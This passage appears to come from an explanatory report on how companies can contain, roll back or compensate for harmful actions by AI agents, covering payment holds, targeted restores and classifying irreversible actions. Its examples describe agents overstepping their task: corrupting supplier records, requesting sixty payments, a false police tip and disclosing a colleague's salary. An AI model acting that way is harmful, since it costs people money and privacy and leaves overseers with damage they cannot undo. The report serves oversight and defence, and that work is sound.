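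NIST, NSA and CISA call for organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent. Restarting the invoice agent with the same instructions, memory and permissions could repeat the failure. The agencies also call for coordination with affected parties. In the Philadelphia case, coordination with the police came only 81 days after the false tip.

### What a company can undo

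The company can undo an action in two ways. It can restore an earlier state, such as the old version of a supplier's record. It can also take a new action that compensates for the first, such as asking a supplier to refund a duplicate payment, but this often depends on someone else's cooperation.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Restore the old record | Payments already sent to the wrong account |
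| Delete emails | Restore them from a backup | Any emails that arrived after the last backup |
| Pay a supplier twice | Cancel the payment or ask for a refund | The loss, if the supplier refuses or has closed |
| Cancel someone's gym reservation | Book the place again | The lost place, if someone else has taken it |
| Send one supplier's prices to another | None | The recipient's knowledge |

A disclosure is different from the rest because deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it.

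Restoring data also has side effects. Suppose the company backs up its supplier database at midnight, the agent corrupts 12 records at 10:00, and a clerk notices at 15:00. Restoring the whole database would erase everything staff had entered since midnight. With a log of each change, the company could restore only the 12 records, then look for payments that had relied on the corrupted data.

Many actions are reversible only for a while. The $6,200 payment could be cancelled until 17:00, but a clerk who checks the account each morning would never see an afternoon payment in time. The company could fix this by holding every payment for 24 hours, which would delay each one by a day. If an agent went wrong in the evening and requested sixty payments of $10,000, the clerk would see them all the next morning and could cancel them before any of the $600,000 left the account.

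#### Evidence on rollback

There is much more advice about rollback than evidence of how well it works. The six agencies recommend rollback mechanisms that return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", meaning an earlier, reliable configuration of the agent. This may prevent further errors but doesn't restore deleted files or lost money. Wallsten and Oh Lam list monitoring with rollback among the most common requests to NIST. Elastic, a software company, proposed a system that isolates suspicious agents and rolls back their actions before errors spread. Neither the agencies' guidance nor Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary gives results for rollback.

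#### Reversibility before efficiency

The six agencies rank reversibility above efficiency for now because they expect agents to behave in unexpected ways and doubt that current tests would reveal how. A company can't deliberately block a harmful action it hasn't foreseen, but it can still reverse the action if it notices in time.

Anthropic warns that requiring approval for every action would remove much of the benefit of using agents. A company can avoid some of that loss by not requiring a person to approve actions it can easily undo. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so a company could review those closely and let most others proceed.

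Someone has to identify the irreversible actions first. MCP lets a tool's description mark an action as destructive, and a model can learn to pause before such actions. Anthropic says that neither method is fully reliable, partly because the model has incomplete information about its surroundings. Deleting a file, for example, does serious damage only if no backup exists. The organisation knows what it has backed up, so it is better placed to classify the actions.

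A company must also detect harm before it can reverse it, and some harm leaves little to detect. An agent that infers the salary of a user's colleague and tells the user has changed no records and moved no money. The user already knows the figure by the time anyone finds the entry in the log, so the company can prevent this harm only by limiting what the agent can read or by checking its answer before the user sees it.
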